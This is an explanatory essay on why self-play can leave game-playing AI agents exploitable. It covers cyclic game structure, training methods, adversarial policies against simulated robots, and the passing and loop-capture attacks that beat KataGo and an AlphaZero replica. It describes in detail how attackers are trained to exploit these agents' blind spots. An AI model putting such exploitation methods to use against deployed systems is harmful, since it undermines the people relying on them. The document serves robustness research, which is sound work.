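Self-play works well when beating the latest version of a program also means beating all the earlier ones. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) proved in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that any symmetric zero-sum game between trained agents is the sum of a transitive game, where this condition holds, and a cyclic game, where it doesn't. In the transitive game, each agent has a rating, and the expected result is the difference between the two agents' ratings. Each agent's results in the cyclic game average zero over all opponents.

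In a hypothetical example with three programs, A beats B by an average of 0.5 points a game, B beats C by 0.5, and C beats A by 0.2. Each program's rating is its average result against all three, counting a game against itself as a draw, so A is rated 0.1, B 0 and C −0.1.

| Pairing | Actual result | Difference in rating | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| B against C | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
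| C against A | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

The remainder is rock-paper-scissors with stakes of 0.4. The ratings alone wrongly predict that A beats C. Elo ratings, which chess and Go players use, can fail in the same way because they predict each result from the difference between two players' ratings.

When the cyclic part of a game is large, self-play can improve against one opponent while getting worse against another. Balduzzi and colleagues tested this on Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide limited forces across battlefields, and on a smoother variant of it. In both games, methods that trained against a population of past agents did far better than self-play.

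How cyclic a game appears also depends on which agents take part. In the disc game, one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, each agent is a point on a disc and beats every agent less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) proves that, borderline cases aside, a set of these agents is fully cyclic if the points surround the centre and fully transitive if they don't. A tester can therefore rank the agents perfectly when they are all on one side of the disc, but adding a single agent on the far side can create a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that, in general, an agent that seems worse than another in every respect may belong to a cycle that nobody has seen in full.

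### The spinning-top hypothesis

The cyclic part might still matter little among very strong players. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people play for fun share a shape. If all of a game's strategies are arranged by strength, and the width at each height shows how many of them beat one another in cycles, the result resembles a spinning top. It is narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to almost everything, and wide in the middle, where different styles counter one another. It narrows again near perfect play, where skill decides most games.

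"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of 2^1000 strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. If both players keep to their own half of the board, each can place about 180 stones in any order without capturing anything, and the order can encode roughly 1,000 bits. Each strategy in the proof uses this code to send its identity number. Both players then look up in a shared table which of them should win, and the other resigns. The table can contain any pattern of results, including this cycle. No serious player behaves like this, so the proof doesn't show whether strong programs form cycles.

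The evidence about strong play comes from experiments. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* sampled about 1,000 agents per game, mostly by running standard search algorithms with different depths and random seeds, and included some agents that tried to lose. It computed an equilibrium among the agents, removed the agents used in that equilibrium as a group, and repeated this with the rest until none remained. The size of each group indicates how many styles a player at that level has to cope with. In the real games tested, the groups were largest at middling strength and shrank towards the top, though in Go on a 3×3 board the strongest group still contained more than one strategy.

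The researchers also simulated training with populations of different sizes, repeatedly replacing the oldest member with an agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but almost all populations above a critical size reached the best strategies. Self-play against the latest version amounts to a population of one, which is enough when there are no cycles. The hypothesis suggests that it may also be nearly enough for a program that starts out strong thanks to tree search or human examples.

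The prediction is that a program far above the human level should beat practically all weaker players, and the few opponents able to beat it should be about as strong as it is. KataGo's losses to an attacker that amateurs can beat contradict this, unless KataGo is still well below the narrow upper part of the spinning top. That is possible, because the tip represents perfect play and nobody knows how far the best Go programs are from it. But in that case, superhuman strength is no evidence that a program is past the levels where strategies beat each other in cycles.

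The sampling is another reason for caution. The search algorithms varied in depth and seed, but none was trained to beat a particular opponent, so the sample would miss adversarial policies. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) also found exceptions to the hypothesis. In data from AlphaStar's training league and two artificial games, the number of cyclic relations correlated strongly with the strength of the strategies, unlike in Hex, a board game that fits the hypothesis.

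Czarnecki and colleagues suspect that cycles cause more trouble for learning algorithms than for people. An algorithm whose only task is to beat a given set of opponents may do so with a strategy that is weak against everyone else. They were describing training failures, but the description also fits the attacker that beat KataGo.

### Methods designed to converge

Fictitious play gives every past policy equal weight, including the bad ones. The double oracle method instead keeps a list of policies, computes an equilibrium for the smaller game in which players may use only those policies, and adds a best response to that equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, if the list contains only rock, the best response is paper. With rock and paper on the list, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so the method adds scissors. With all three, the equilibrium is the equal mixture, and no response gains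 anything against it, so the method stops with an exact solution.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) apply the same idea to large games, using reinforcement learning to find an approximate best response. Each addition to the list requires a full training run. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *NashPG* that, in the worst case, the list has to include every deterministic strategy in the game, and the number of these strategies grows exponentially with the size of the game. Until the list is complete, the mixture is safe only against the opponents already on it.

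Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the standard method for solving poker-like games, does not require computing best responses. A player's regret for an action is how much more that action would have earned than the one the player took. Someone who plays rock against paper loses 1, while paper would have drawn and scissors would have won 1, so the regrets are 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. Under a common rule, the player then chooses each action with probability proportional to its accumulated positive regret, which here means paper a third of the time and scissors two-thirds.

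CFR keeps separate regrets for every information state, meaning everything a player knows when making a decision. It weights each result by the probability that chance and the opponent's choices lead there. With these weights, low regret in each information state implies low regret in the whole game, and the two players' average strategies converge to an equilibrium. But the basic method must go through the entire game tree. Versions that sample parts of the tree can produce very noisy feedback, which neural networks learn from poorly.

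Fictitious play, double oracle and CFR all leave the developer with an average or a mixture of policies. Regularised learning aims for last-iterate convergence. One example is magnetic mirror descent, which chooses the next policy π to maximise

expected value of π − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, current policy)

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The last term limits the size of each step. The middle term, the kind of penalty Leal used, discourages cycling by keeping the policy close to a reference ρ, often one that plays all moves with equal probability. If the reference is fixed, the learner converges to an equilibrium of the game with the penalty included, and that equilibrium may be exploitable in the real game.

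Yu and colleagues remove the distortion by training in rounds. In each round, they let the learner converge, then use the resulting policy as the reference for the next round. DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, used an earlier method of this kind. Yu and colleagues prove that each round of an idealised version brings the policy strictly closer to equilibrium until it reaches equilibrium. Their practical version estimates its updates from sampled games and cuts each round short, and they state that it has no convergence guarantee.

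Savcı, an independent researcher, uses the running average of past policies as the reference. His preprint proves that the newest policy converges if it starts close enough to certain equilibria, but only conjectures that it converges from further away. In 40 training runs with neural networks, none collapsed into an easily exploitable policy, compared with 10 out of 40 when the reference was a snapshot replaced every 200 updates. This advantage depends on the settings, and across the full range he tested, the two methods' collapse rates were statistically indistinguishable.

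Savcı also found a case in which training settled on an exploitable policy. In larger payoff-table games, a strong pull made the policy and its running average agree and almost stop changing while exploitability was still about 0.1. Without the pull, the same algorithm reduced exploitability to about 10^−7. A developer who checked only whether the policy had stopped changing would have considered both runs successful.

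### Measured exploitability in small games

Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exact exploitability for five games, each with 6 to 27 million information states. Four of them are versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries to use an occupied cell loses the turn. The researchers ran 512 iterations of several methods that store the whole strategy as a table, including discounted CFR, which gives less weight to early regrets.

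| Game | Fictitious play | CFR | Discounted CFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 0.0000002 | 0.0000004 | 0.0000004 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt dark Hex | 0.193 | 0.030 | 0.0010 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.287 | 0.016 | 0.0004 |

Dark Hex is easy because the first player can win every game without randomising. In the other three games, fictitious play remains far from an equilibrium, although it would eventually reach one.

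The researchers then compared seven neural-network algorithms in 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each. Ordinary policy-gradient methods in self-play did best, matching or beating neural versions of fictitious play, double oracle (PSRO) and CFR. In each of the four board games, the median PSRO configuration ended with an exploitability of at least 0.98, where 1 is the maximum. The policy-gradient methods needed an unusually large bonus for playing unpredictably. The best values were between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in popular software range from 0 to 0.01. Bad settings may therefore explain some of self-play's poor reputation in these games. Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have settled the matter, since they tested only one version of each rival approach and all the algorithms were still improving when training stopped.

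Even the good results were some way from equilibrium. In a check on their code, the researchers trained magnetic mirror descent on phantom tic-tac-toe and estimated its exploitability at about 0.14, hundreds of times the figure for discounted CFR. In 2026 Fan and Farina lowered exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned policy-gradient methods in three games with 23 to 52 million information states, mainly by reducing noise in the training signal. They note that no general convergence theorem covers their method when it uses neural networks. They cite a proof that simpler forms of regularised learning converge in time polynomial in the number of states, but Go has too many states for even one step per state to be feasible.

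Success in these games may not carry over to larger ones. Rudolph and colleagues point out that in small benchmarks such as Leduc poker, which has 936 information states, a learner revisits the same few situations and has to get its action probabilities exactly right. In a large game, it has to play well in a huge number of situations it has never seen. The games in their study lie between these extremes, because a run of 10 million steps cannot visit all 23 million information states of abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe.

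The ranking of methods can also change with the size of the game. Yu and colleagues replaced the update rule in the method behind DeepNash with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. This sometimes made the results worse in Kuhn and Leduc poker but improved them substantially in larger games. A developer who tested only on toy poker could therefore have chosen the worse method for larger games.

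No-limit Texas hold'em, Battleship and a large version of the bluffing game liar's dice each have more than 10^20 information states, too many to calculate exploitability exactly. Yu and colleagues instead trained a new attacker against each finished policy for 10,000 updates. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so they also had the policies play 1,024-game matches against one another. Rudolph and colleagues consider such matches an unsatisfactory measure because the results can form cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors.

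## Simulated robots: the first adversarial policies

In 2019 Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against simulated robots that had learned to run, kick and wrestle through self-play. Their attackers were the first adversarial policies, and several of them won without standing up.

### The games, the victims and the attackers

Bansal and colleagues had built the games in a physics simulator and released the trained players in 2018. Gleave and colleagues attacked players from four of the games.

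| Game | How to win | Victims attacked |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | The runner has to reach a finish line, and the blocker has to prevent it | 1 |
| Kick and Defend | The kicker has to score a penalty, and the goalkeeper has to prevent it while staying near the goal | 3 |
| Sumo Humans | Two humanoid robots share a round arena, and the one still standing when the other falls wins | 3 |
| Sumo Ants | The same contest between four-legged robots | 4 |

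Each player observes the position and velocity of its own joints, the contact forces on them, and the position of its opponent's joints. The victims had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion timesteps, or small steps of the simulation. They practised against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, which should reduce cycling.

The attackers trained for 20 million timesteps with the policy-gradient algorithm PPO. They received a reward for winning and a penalty for losing or drawing, and this scoring did not encourage odd behaviour. Training one attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores. Gleave and colleagues trained five attackers per victim from different random starting points and reported detailed results for the best one.

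### Where the attack worked and where it did poorly

The clearest success was in You Shall Not Pass. The blocker that had trained alongside the runner won 47% of games, and the adversarial blocker won 86%. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position and stayed there, and the runner fell over without the two touching. Counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1, the blocker's average score rose by 0.78 a game, from −0.06 to 0.72. A gain this large shows that self-play had left the original pair far from equilibrium.

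In Kick and Defend, the adversarial goalkeeper also stayed on the ground, and it did better than the normal goalkeepers against the median victim. This result is less impressive because the kickers often failed even without a real defender. Goalkeepers that moved at random or not at all won as many as 30% to 50% of games.

In Sumo Humans, the attacker loses if it falls, so it learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the arena. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the attacker won 62% and 45% of games, less than the best normal opponents did. Gleave and colleagues had also changed a rule so that a player that fell before its opponent touched it lost, instead of getting a draw. The victims had trained under the original rule, which penalised such falls less, and this may account for some of the attacker's wins. The attack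 did poorly in Sumo Ants.

### Why lying on the floor beats a runner

The adversary's particular movements must have mattered, not just their unfamiliarity to the runner. Blockers that moved at random or lay motionless were unfamiliar too, but they won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass. The same was true in the sumo games.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether those movements physically got in the runner's way by blinding the runner to its opponent. They replaced the runner's reading of the blocker's position with a fixed value typical of the start of a game, and left the rest of the runner unchanged. The table shows how often each blocker won.

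| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

Blinding the runner to its opponent made it do worse against a normal blocker, which it could no longer dodge, but almost unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning through what the runner saw, not by physically obstructing it. An ideal decision-maker never does worse with more information, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. The runner had not learned to ignore its opponent's posture when that posture was irrelevant.

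The four results also form a cycle. The adversary beats the normal runner, which narrowly beats the normal blocker, which beats the blinded runner, which beats the adversary. Gleave and colleagues point out that one would expect skill to decide games like these, since professional footballers and sumo wrestlers reliably beat amateurs. They recommend caution about self-play and other methods that assume a single ranking by skill.

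The researchers then recorded the victims' activations, the numbers that a neural network's internal units compute at each timestep, and fitted a statistical model to those from games against a normal opponent. According to this model, the adversary produced the least typical activations of any opponent, which supports the idea that it pushed the networks into states they had rarely or never been in during training. But unusual activations alone do not make a victim lose, since the random opponent produced activations in the victims that were only slightly more typical, and it hardly ever won outside Kick and Defend.

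Gleave and colleagues also suspected that an attack is easier when the attacker controls more of what the victim observes. A humanoid's joint positions contribute 24 numbers to its opponent's observations, and an ant's contribute 15. The attacker's much lower win rate in Sumo Ants fits this hypothesis, but a four-legged robot is presumably also harder to topple.

### Retraining the victim

One defence is to train the victim against the adversary. In You Shall Not Pass, this reduced the adversary's win rate to around 10%, but the runner became much worse at playing against a normal blocker. Training the runner against both opponents protected it equally well from the adversary and reduced this side effect, though the normal blocker still won 57% of games, about ten percentage points more than before retraining.

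Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and also beat the original runner. But they won differently, by lying where the runner would trip over them. Retraining seems to have stopped the runners from falling over when they saw a contorted opponent, but left them vulnerable to being physically tripped. The researchers saw this as a reason to try the defence on a larger scale, with a growing and more varied set of opponents.

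Later attacks were stronger. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also trained the attacker to change the victim's actions as much as possible. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, report that this raised the success rate considerably in You Shall Not Pass and a version of Pong. With another improved attack, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, found that retraining against strong adversaries made agents more resistant. However, they did not train new attackers against the retrained agents, as Czempin and Gleave (2022) note in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, so those agents may still lose to a new adversary.

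### Training against a population

Czempin and Gleave suspected that earlier victims had met too few kinds of opponent. They trained a main agent against a population of *n* opponents that were identical except for their random starting weights. Training alternated between improving the opponents against a fixed main agent and improving the main agent against all of them. Every agent trained for 25 million timesteps, so the whole procedure took *n* + 1 times as much training as ordinary self-play. The researchers then froze the main agent and trained new attackers against it for up to 50 million timesteps.

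They used two games with far fewer inputs than the humanoid robot games, so the results may not carry over to more complicated ones. In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid with obstacles and score by hitting each other with a beam. In Simple Push, a defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and an aggressor has to work this out by watching the defender. The aggressor scores by getting close to the target while keeping the defender away from it.

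The attack failed in the original version of Simple Push. Czempin and Gleave then added a channel that let each player send its opponent symbols from a fixed set. The symbols had no effect on movement or scoring, so a perfect player would ignore them. Attackers learned to beat their victims when the set had 50 or more symbols, but failed when it had fewer than 25. This is better evidence than the comparison between humanoids and ants that extra inputs make a victim vulnerable, because the players' bodies and the aim of the game stayed the same.

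In Laser Tag, attackers needed fewer than 15 million timesteps on average to outperform a victim trained by self-play, although some of these victims were hard to beat. Training the victim against a population of 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents generally slowed the attack, though the results were quite noisy. Attackers needed almost twice as many timesteps against a victim trained with 80 opponents as against a self-play victim, but the defender had spent 81 times as much computation.

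The comparison changes if the attackers train for longer. Those facing population-trained victims kept improving and came out ahead on average, while those facing self-play victims got worse after about 20 million timesteps. Self-play therefore looked more robust by the end of training. Czempin and Gleave attribute the attackers' decline to unstable training. The decline would not protect a victim in practice, because an attacker can save its best version and use that one.

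Results were more encouraging in Simple Push, where training against only two opponents made the aggressor clearly more robust than self-play did. Using 4, 8 or 16 opponents brought no further improvement. Attackers had to train for at least as long as the victim to outperform it, and even with twice the victim's training their advantage was small. Czempin and Gleave think the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows. Simple Push has only a handful, while Laser Tag has many variations. Czarnecki and colleagues similarly found that populations need to be large enough to cover the competing styles at a given level of play. Nobody knows how large that is for a complex game, where each additional opponent also takes longer to train.

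Czempin and Gleave argue that the extra computation is often acceptable, because a developer may have far more computing power than an attacker and can limit how often outsiders play against the system. They tested only the original 2019 attack, so a stronger one might have needed fewer timesteps.

### Defences with a proof

Other researchers tried to design training methods that provably produce a robust policy. To prevent cycling, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, train a victim and an attacker together but let the attacker learn much faster. The attacker therefore stays close to a best response to the victim, so the victim's updates improve its results against roughly the worst opponent it could meet.

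Liu and colleagues prove that the victim's exploitability, averaged over training, approaches the lowest achievable level. The proof covers only policies stored as tables, so it does not apply to a neural network controlling a robot whose joints can take any angle. The training required grows with the number of states. They also tested the method on RoboSumo, a different robot wrestling game, where new attackers did worse against victims trained with the method than against victims trained by self-play or fictitious play.

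PATROL, a method Guo and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps several policies for each player (two in most of the experiments) and trains each one against whichever opposing policy does best against it. The researchers prove that an idealised version converges to an approximate equilibrium, but acknowledge that the minimum result this guarantees varies by game and may be low.

They tested PATROL in the same four robot games and in Pong and StarCraft II. Attackers generally won less often against players trained with PATROL than against players trained by self-play, though the difference was small in Sumo Ants. The attackers also stopped behaving strangely, which suggests they had found no easy way to confuse the victim.

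Guo and colleagues also found that new attackers won less often against the PATROL player than the opponent it had trained with did. They take this as evidence that the player's worst-case performance is close to its performance against that opponent. But it also shows that the attackers were not very good, since a best response would have done at least as well as an opponent the researchers already had. The attackers' results are therefore weak evidence that no other attacker could win more often than that opponent.

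### Were the victims simply too weak?

Gleave and colleagues describe their victims as state of the art, but that did not mean human level. A person would presumably step around a blocker lying on the floor. The attacks might therefore show only that mediocre players have obvious weaknesses. Liu and colleagues attribute successful attacks on competitively trained agents to imperfect training.

The results for PATROL give this objection some support. The released robots from which Gleave and colleagues had taken their victims won only 12% to 32% of games against PATROL's players across the four contests, which shows that they had a lot of room to improve. PATROL's players also ignored the strange movements of adversaries trained against self-play victims, so better training can remove at least some of these weaknesses.

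Poor balance and slow legs cannot fully explain the runner's losses, because the same body and network beat the adversary 99% of the time once the runner could not see it. But learning which observations to ignore is also part of playing well, and a stronger runner might have learned it. We cannot tell from the robot games whether this kind of weakness disappears as a system improves. Testing that requires a victim already better than any human, such as a top Go program.

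## Go: the attacks on KataGo and AlphaZero

KataGo is a much harder target than a simulated robot. Gleave (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, lists two hypotheses that motivated the attack on it. One is that adversarial weaknesses disappear once a system is strongly superhuman. The other is that they are mistakes of quick, intuitive judgment that looking ahead would correct. KataGo looks ahead with a tree search, and its operator can set how much it searches, so researchers can use it to test both hypotheses.

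The researchers already had reason to suspect a weakness, because KataGo misplayed some specially composed positions. In one, Black has several disconnected groups and can always win by following a simple rule. If White plays between two groups, Black connects those two, and otherwise connects any other pair. When KataGo played both sides, it lost 40% of the games as Black. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because a single wrong reply in a long sequence loses the game. But real games don't lead to positions like this, so an attacker would have to beat KataGo from an empty board.

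### The rules of Go and KataGo's strength

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19×19 points. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Players may pass, and the game ends when both pass in succession. Each player then scores the points they occupy or surround, and White gets a bonus for moving second (6.5 points in these games).

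KataGo's strength depends on its number of visits, the positions it examines in its tree search before each move. With one visit, it effectively does no search and plays a move that its neural network suggests. Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's strength on a public Elo scale for professional players, where a lead of 400 points means winning about 90% of games. The best human player at the time was rated 3,845.

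| Visits per move | Estimated rating | Compared with humans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 2,738 | Weak professional |
| 8 | 3,063 | Among the top 500 in the world |
| 512 | 4,500 | More than 600 points above the best player |

Each tenfold increase in visits adds a roughly constant number of points. The estimates start from ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, and link it to KataGo through a chain of matches between programs. This method assumes that strength is transitive, which the attack gives reason to doubt. Still, the lead at 512 visits is large enough that moderate errors would not erase it, and KataGo used at least 4,096 visits in the most important tests.

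### Training an opponent for KataGo

Wang and colleagues adapted AlphaZero's training method, but their attacker played against a frozen KataGo instead of a copy of itself. The attacker learned only from its own turns, because training on KataGo's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

They also changed the tree search. On the program's own turns, an ordinary search tries the move with the highest

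average value + α · p · √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

Here p is the probability that the network gives the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of times the search has reached the position, and α is a constant. The second term favours moves with a high p that the search has rarely tried. On the opponent's turns, the search uses the same network and looks for the move that is worst for the program. This works in self-play, where the opponent does have the same network.

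The adversarial search keeps this formula for the attacker's turns, but on KataGo's turns it samples a move from KataGo's network. Suppose an attacking move loses if the opponent replies correctly and wins otherwise. An ordinary search that finds the correct reply scores the move close to −1 and rejects it. If KataGo's network gives the correct reply a probability of 5%, the adversarial search scores the move 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 and plays it.

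This version models KataGo as if it played without search, so it underestimates an opponent that looks ahead. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search on every simulated KataGo turn, which multiplies the computation required by KataGo's number of visits. The researchers trained with the faster version and used the more accurate one only in some tests.

Evaluating a position with the attacker's small network took about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's network needed. The attacker's weights started out random, partly because the rules of the attack did not allow copying KataGo's and partly because the researchers wanted it to explore for weaknesses rather than become another strong Go player. It trained first against early versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger version whenever it won more than half its games. Like KataGo, it learned to predict details such as who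 would own each point at the end, so it could learn even from games it lost.

In the longer of two training runs, the attacker eventually beat KataGo's strongest network when that network played without search. The researchers then let KataGo search, raising its visits in steps to 131,072 per move. The attacker had to win 75% of its games to advance through most of these later stages.

### The passing exploit

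The shorter run produced an attacker that won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Training the attacker took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work on one V100 graphics processor), at most 0.13% of the GPU-days used to train KataGo, which took at least 15,881.

The attacker secures one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board, and leaves a few stray stones in KataGo's area. The attacker then passes, and KataGo, apparently far ahead, passes too, which ends the game. Under the computer scoring rules, an empty region counts for a player only if it borders that player's stones alone. Stray stones are removed only if the stones surrounding them would survive even if their owner passed on every turn. KataGo's stones don't yet meet this condition, so the stray stones stay on the board and most of KataGo's territory counts for neither player.

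KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games and won the other three. After KataGo's last move, its network always gave it a winning chance above 99.5%. The network predicted an average win of about 135 points when KataGo was one move from losing by about 86. The attacker's network predicted the attacker's win rate almost exactly, so neural networks can evaluate these positions, but KataGo had not learned to do so through self-play.

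Gleave and colleagues report in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that some Go players doubted this was a real exploit. Two humans would agree that the stray stones were dead and that KataGo had won. If they disagreed, they could play on until KataGo captured the stones.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo's network receives the scoring rules as an input, and that they had switched off the optional settings that make it pass the way humans do. They also point out that KataGo had trained on these rules at least as much as on any others. But training mixed many sets of rules, so even the most-used set could be a small share of the data. KataGo's developer estimated this set's share at between a few percent and 20%, depending on how one counts close variants.

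The exploit is genuine in the sense that KataGo lost the game it was configured to play, but the Go players are right that it reveals little about KataGo's ability to fight over territory. It also stops working as KataGo searches more. At 8 visits, the attacker won 15% of games with the search that used less compute and 88% with the more accurate one. At 16 visits, the attacker won only 8% with the more accurate search. By 32 visits it could no longer exploit KataGo, so the passing exploit never beat a superhuman version.

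Wang and colleagues patched KataGo by forbidding it to pass while it still had useful moves to make. The attacker then lost all 1,600 test games. But the patch also forced KataGo to move in some standoffs where both players should pass, because whoever moves first loses stones. In a separate experiment, an attacker that started from an early KataGo network learned to set up these standoffs.

### The cyclic exploit

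The longer training run, against the patched KataGo, produced an attacker that wins by capturing stones. It lures KataGo into building a group that forms a closed loop, then surrounds and captures that group.

In a typical game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. At move 20, the attacker began building a small square of stones that looked dead. KataGo surrounded them, and its own stones eventually joined into a ring. From move 74, the attacker gradually enclosed the ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that someone who had played for only a few months might have found. It played elsewhere and lost the ring, which lost it the game.

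The table shows the attacker's results against KataGo without the patch. The attacker used 600 visits throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The attacker did about as well against the patched version at 4,096 visits, winning 95.7%, so the exploit works with or without the patch. The figure for 10 million visits is less certain, since 36 wins in 50 games is compatible with a true win rate from about 58% to 83%. Even a 58% win rate would be remarkable at that setting, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

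In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture. The estimate then collapsed, often only one move before the attacker took the group, though in some games it swung back and forth first. The attacker's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggests that the network miscounts the liberties of a group that forms a loop. Information about a group passes through the network from stone to stone. In a loop, it can come back to where it started, and the network may count the same liberties again, making the group look very safe. Such loops are rare in normal games, so self-play would seldom have corrected the mistake.

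Wang and colleagues found some supporting evidence inside the network. They compared pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete loop and one with a gap in the loop. In one late layer, a few sets of units responded very differently to the two positions. The same units' responses changed little when the researchers changed an irrelevant stone in a position where the loop was already broken. This suggests where to look for the error, but it doesn't show that the network counts liberties twice.

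### Other programs and human players

The attacker also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero at 40,000 visits and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo at 80,000, though it had trained against neither. These win rates are low, but the attacker was still predicting KataGo's moves rather than its actual opponent's. Gleave and colleagues estimate that the best human players would struggle to win 1% of games against either program.

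Humans were better than the attacker at adapting the exploit. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the strategy without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a public Go server, a KataGo-based bot that someone outside the team had set up. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically any opponent.

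Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. Other players have since used the strategy against three more strong programs, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The weakness is therefore not limited to one set of weights, and players can exploit it without following an exact sequence of moves.

The attacker wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits but loses to novices, so no single Elo rating can account for its results. A 97.3% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points, which would put the attacker more than 1,200 points above the best human.

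The attack also worked poorly against one of KataGo's earliest and weakest networks. Pelrine's analysis of the attacker at an earlier stage of training suggests that this was because the network often made unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save the group. Stronger networks didn't defend groups they evaluated as safe. Improving at ordinary Go may therefore have made KataGo easier to exploit in this way.

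### How much search helps

KataGo lost less often when it searched more, but this doesn't show that search corrected its misjudgment of loops. The attacker modelled KataGo as if it didn't search, so the model became less accurate as KataGo searched more. With more search, KataGo might also have built fewer loops without judging them any better.

Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where it could still have won. When they let it search those positions with 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of the ten.

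These games came from an older attacker that had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. The final attacker set deeper traps. In a sample of 25 games against KataGo with 10 million visits, it captured the group an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 in the older attacker's games. The researchers also gave KataGo five positions from games it had lost at 1 million visits and let it search a billion positions for each. It still chose a losing move every time.

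Search can fail even with a billion visits because it uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Unless a line continues almost to the capture, the network will still evaluate the loop as safe. With only five plausible moves per turn, there are about 390,000 lines eight moves deep and 25 times as many ten moves deep. The network also guides the search, so moves that defend a group it rates as safe may get few visits.

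The measured win rates probably understate how exploitable KataGo is. At 1 million visits, KataGo won nine of the 50 games, but in five of those the attacker had trapped a loop and then let it escape. With the more accurate search, the attacker found the right move in all five positions. In two of them, it needed to simulate only 10 visits of KataGo's search per turn. Giving the attacker more than about 600 visits of its own did not help.

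### AlphaZero and approximate best responses

Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind found a similar weakness in a replica of AlphaZero. They trained an opponent against it, which they call an approximate best response. As in the attack on KataGo, the opponent's tree search takes the victim's moves from the victim's own policy. According to Wang and colleagues, the opponent won 90% of its games against the replica without search and 65% against the replica with 800 visits. Timbers and colleagues also increased the victim's search during training, but they didn't start against earlier versions of the victim.

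Their method also works in games with hidden information, such as poker. The search samples the opponent's possible hands, weighting each by how well it fits the opponent's play. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to hold a king or a jack, always bets with the king, and bets a third of the time with the jack. After a bet, the king is three times as likely as the jack, so the search uses a king in three-quarters of its simulations.

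Timbers and colleagues first tested the method in two-player limit hold'em against an opponent playing randomly, where they knew how much a perfect attacker could win. The method won about 90% of that amount. Local best response, an older method that combines a shallow search with poker-specific rules of thumb, won about 65%. A random player is easy to exploit, though, so the newer method may win a smaller share of the maximum against a strong one.

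If the attacker plays each colour equally often, winning 65% of games means an average gain of 0.3 per game, so AlphaZero's exploitability at 800 visits is at least 0.3. The same calculation gives at least 0.95 for KataGo at 4,096 visits. These figures don't show that AlphaZero is more robust than KataGo, because AlphaZero's attackers trained for only 100,000 learning steps, compared with its own 800,000, and might have improved with more training.

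The replica may not have been superhuman at 800 visits. It had never played a human or KataGo, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength by comparing it with other programs. Depending on the comparison, the estimates ranged from the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly above that of Lee Sedol, the former champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2016.

The AlphaZero result alone therefore can't establish whether superhuman systems are robust. Gleave and colleagues argue that the AlphaZero approach itself is probably vulnerable, because two teams found different exploits in different programs. This is reasonable for Go, where the cyclic exploit also works against several other programs, but neither result shows whether the approach is vulnerable in other games.

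### Whether the attack was too expensive to matter

The cyclic attacker trained for 2,223 GPU-days, 14% of KataGo's total. That is a lot of computation for an attack described as efficient. It is more than four times the 513 GPU-days it took to train an early, world-class version of KataGo, which beat ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero.

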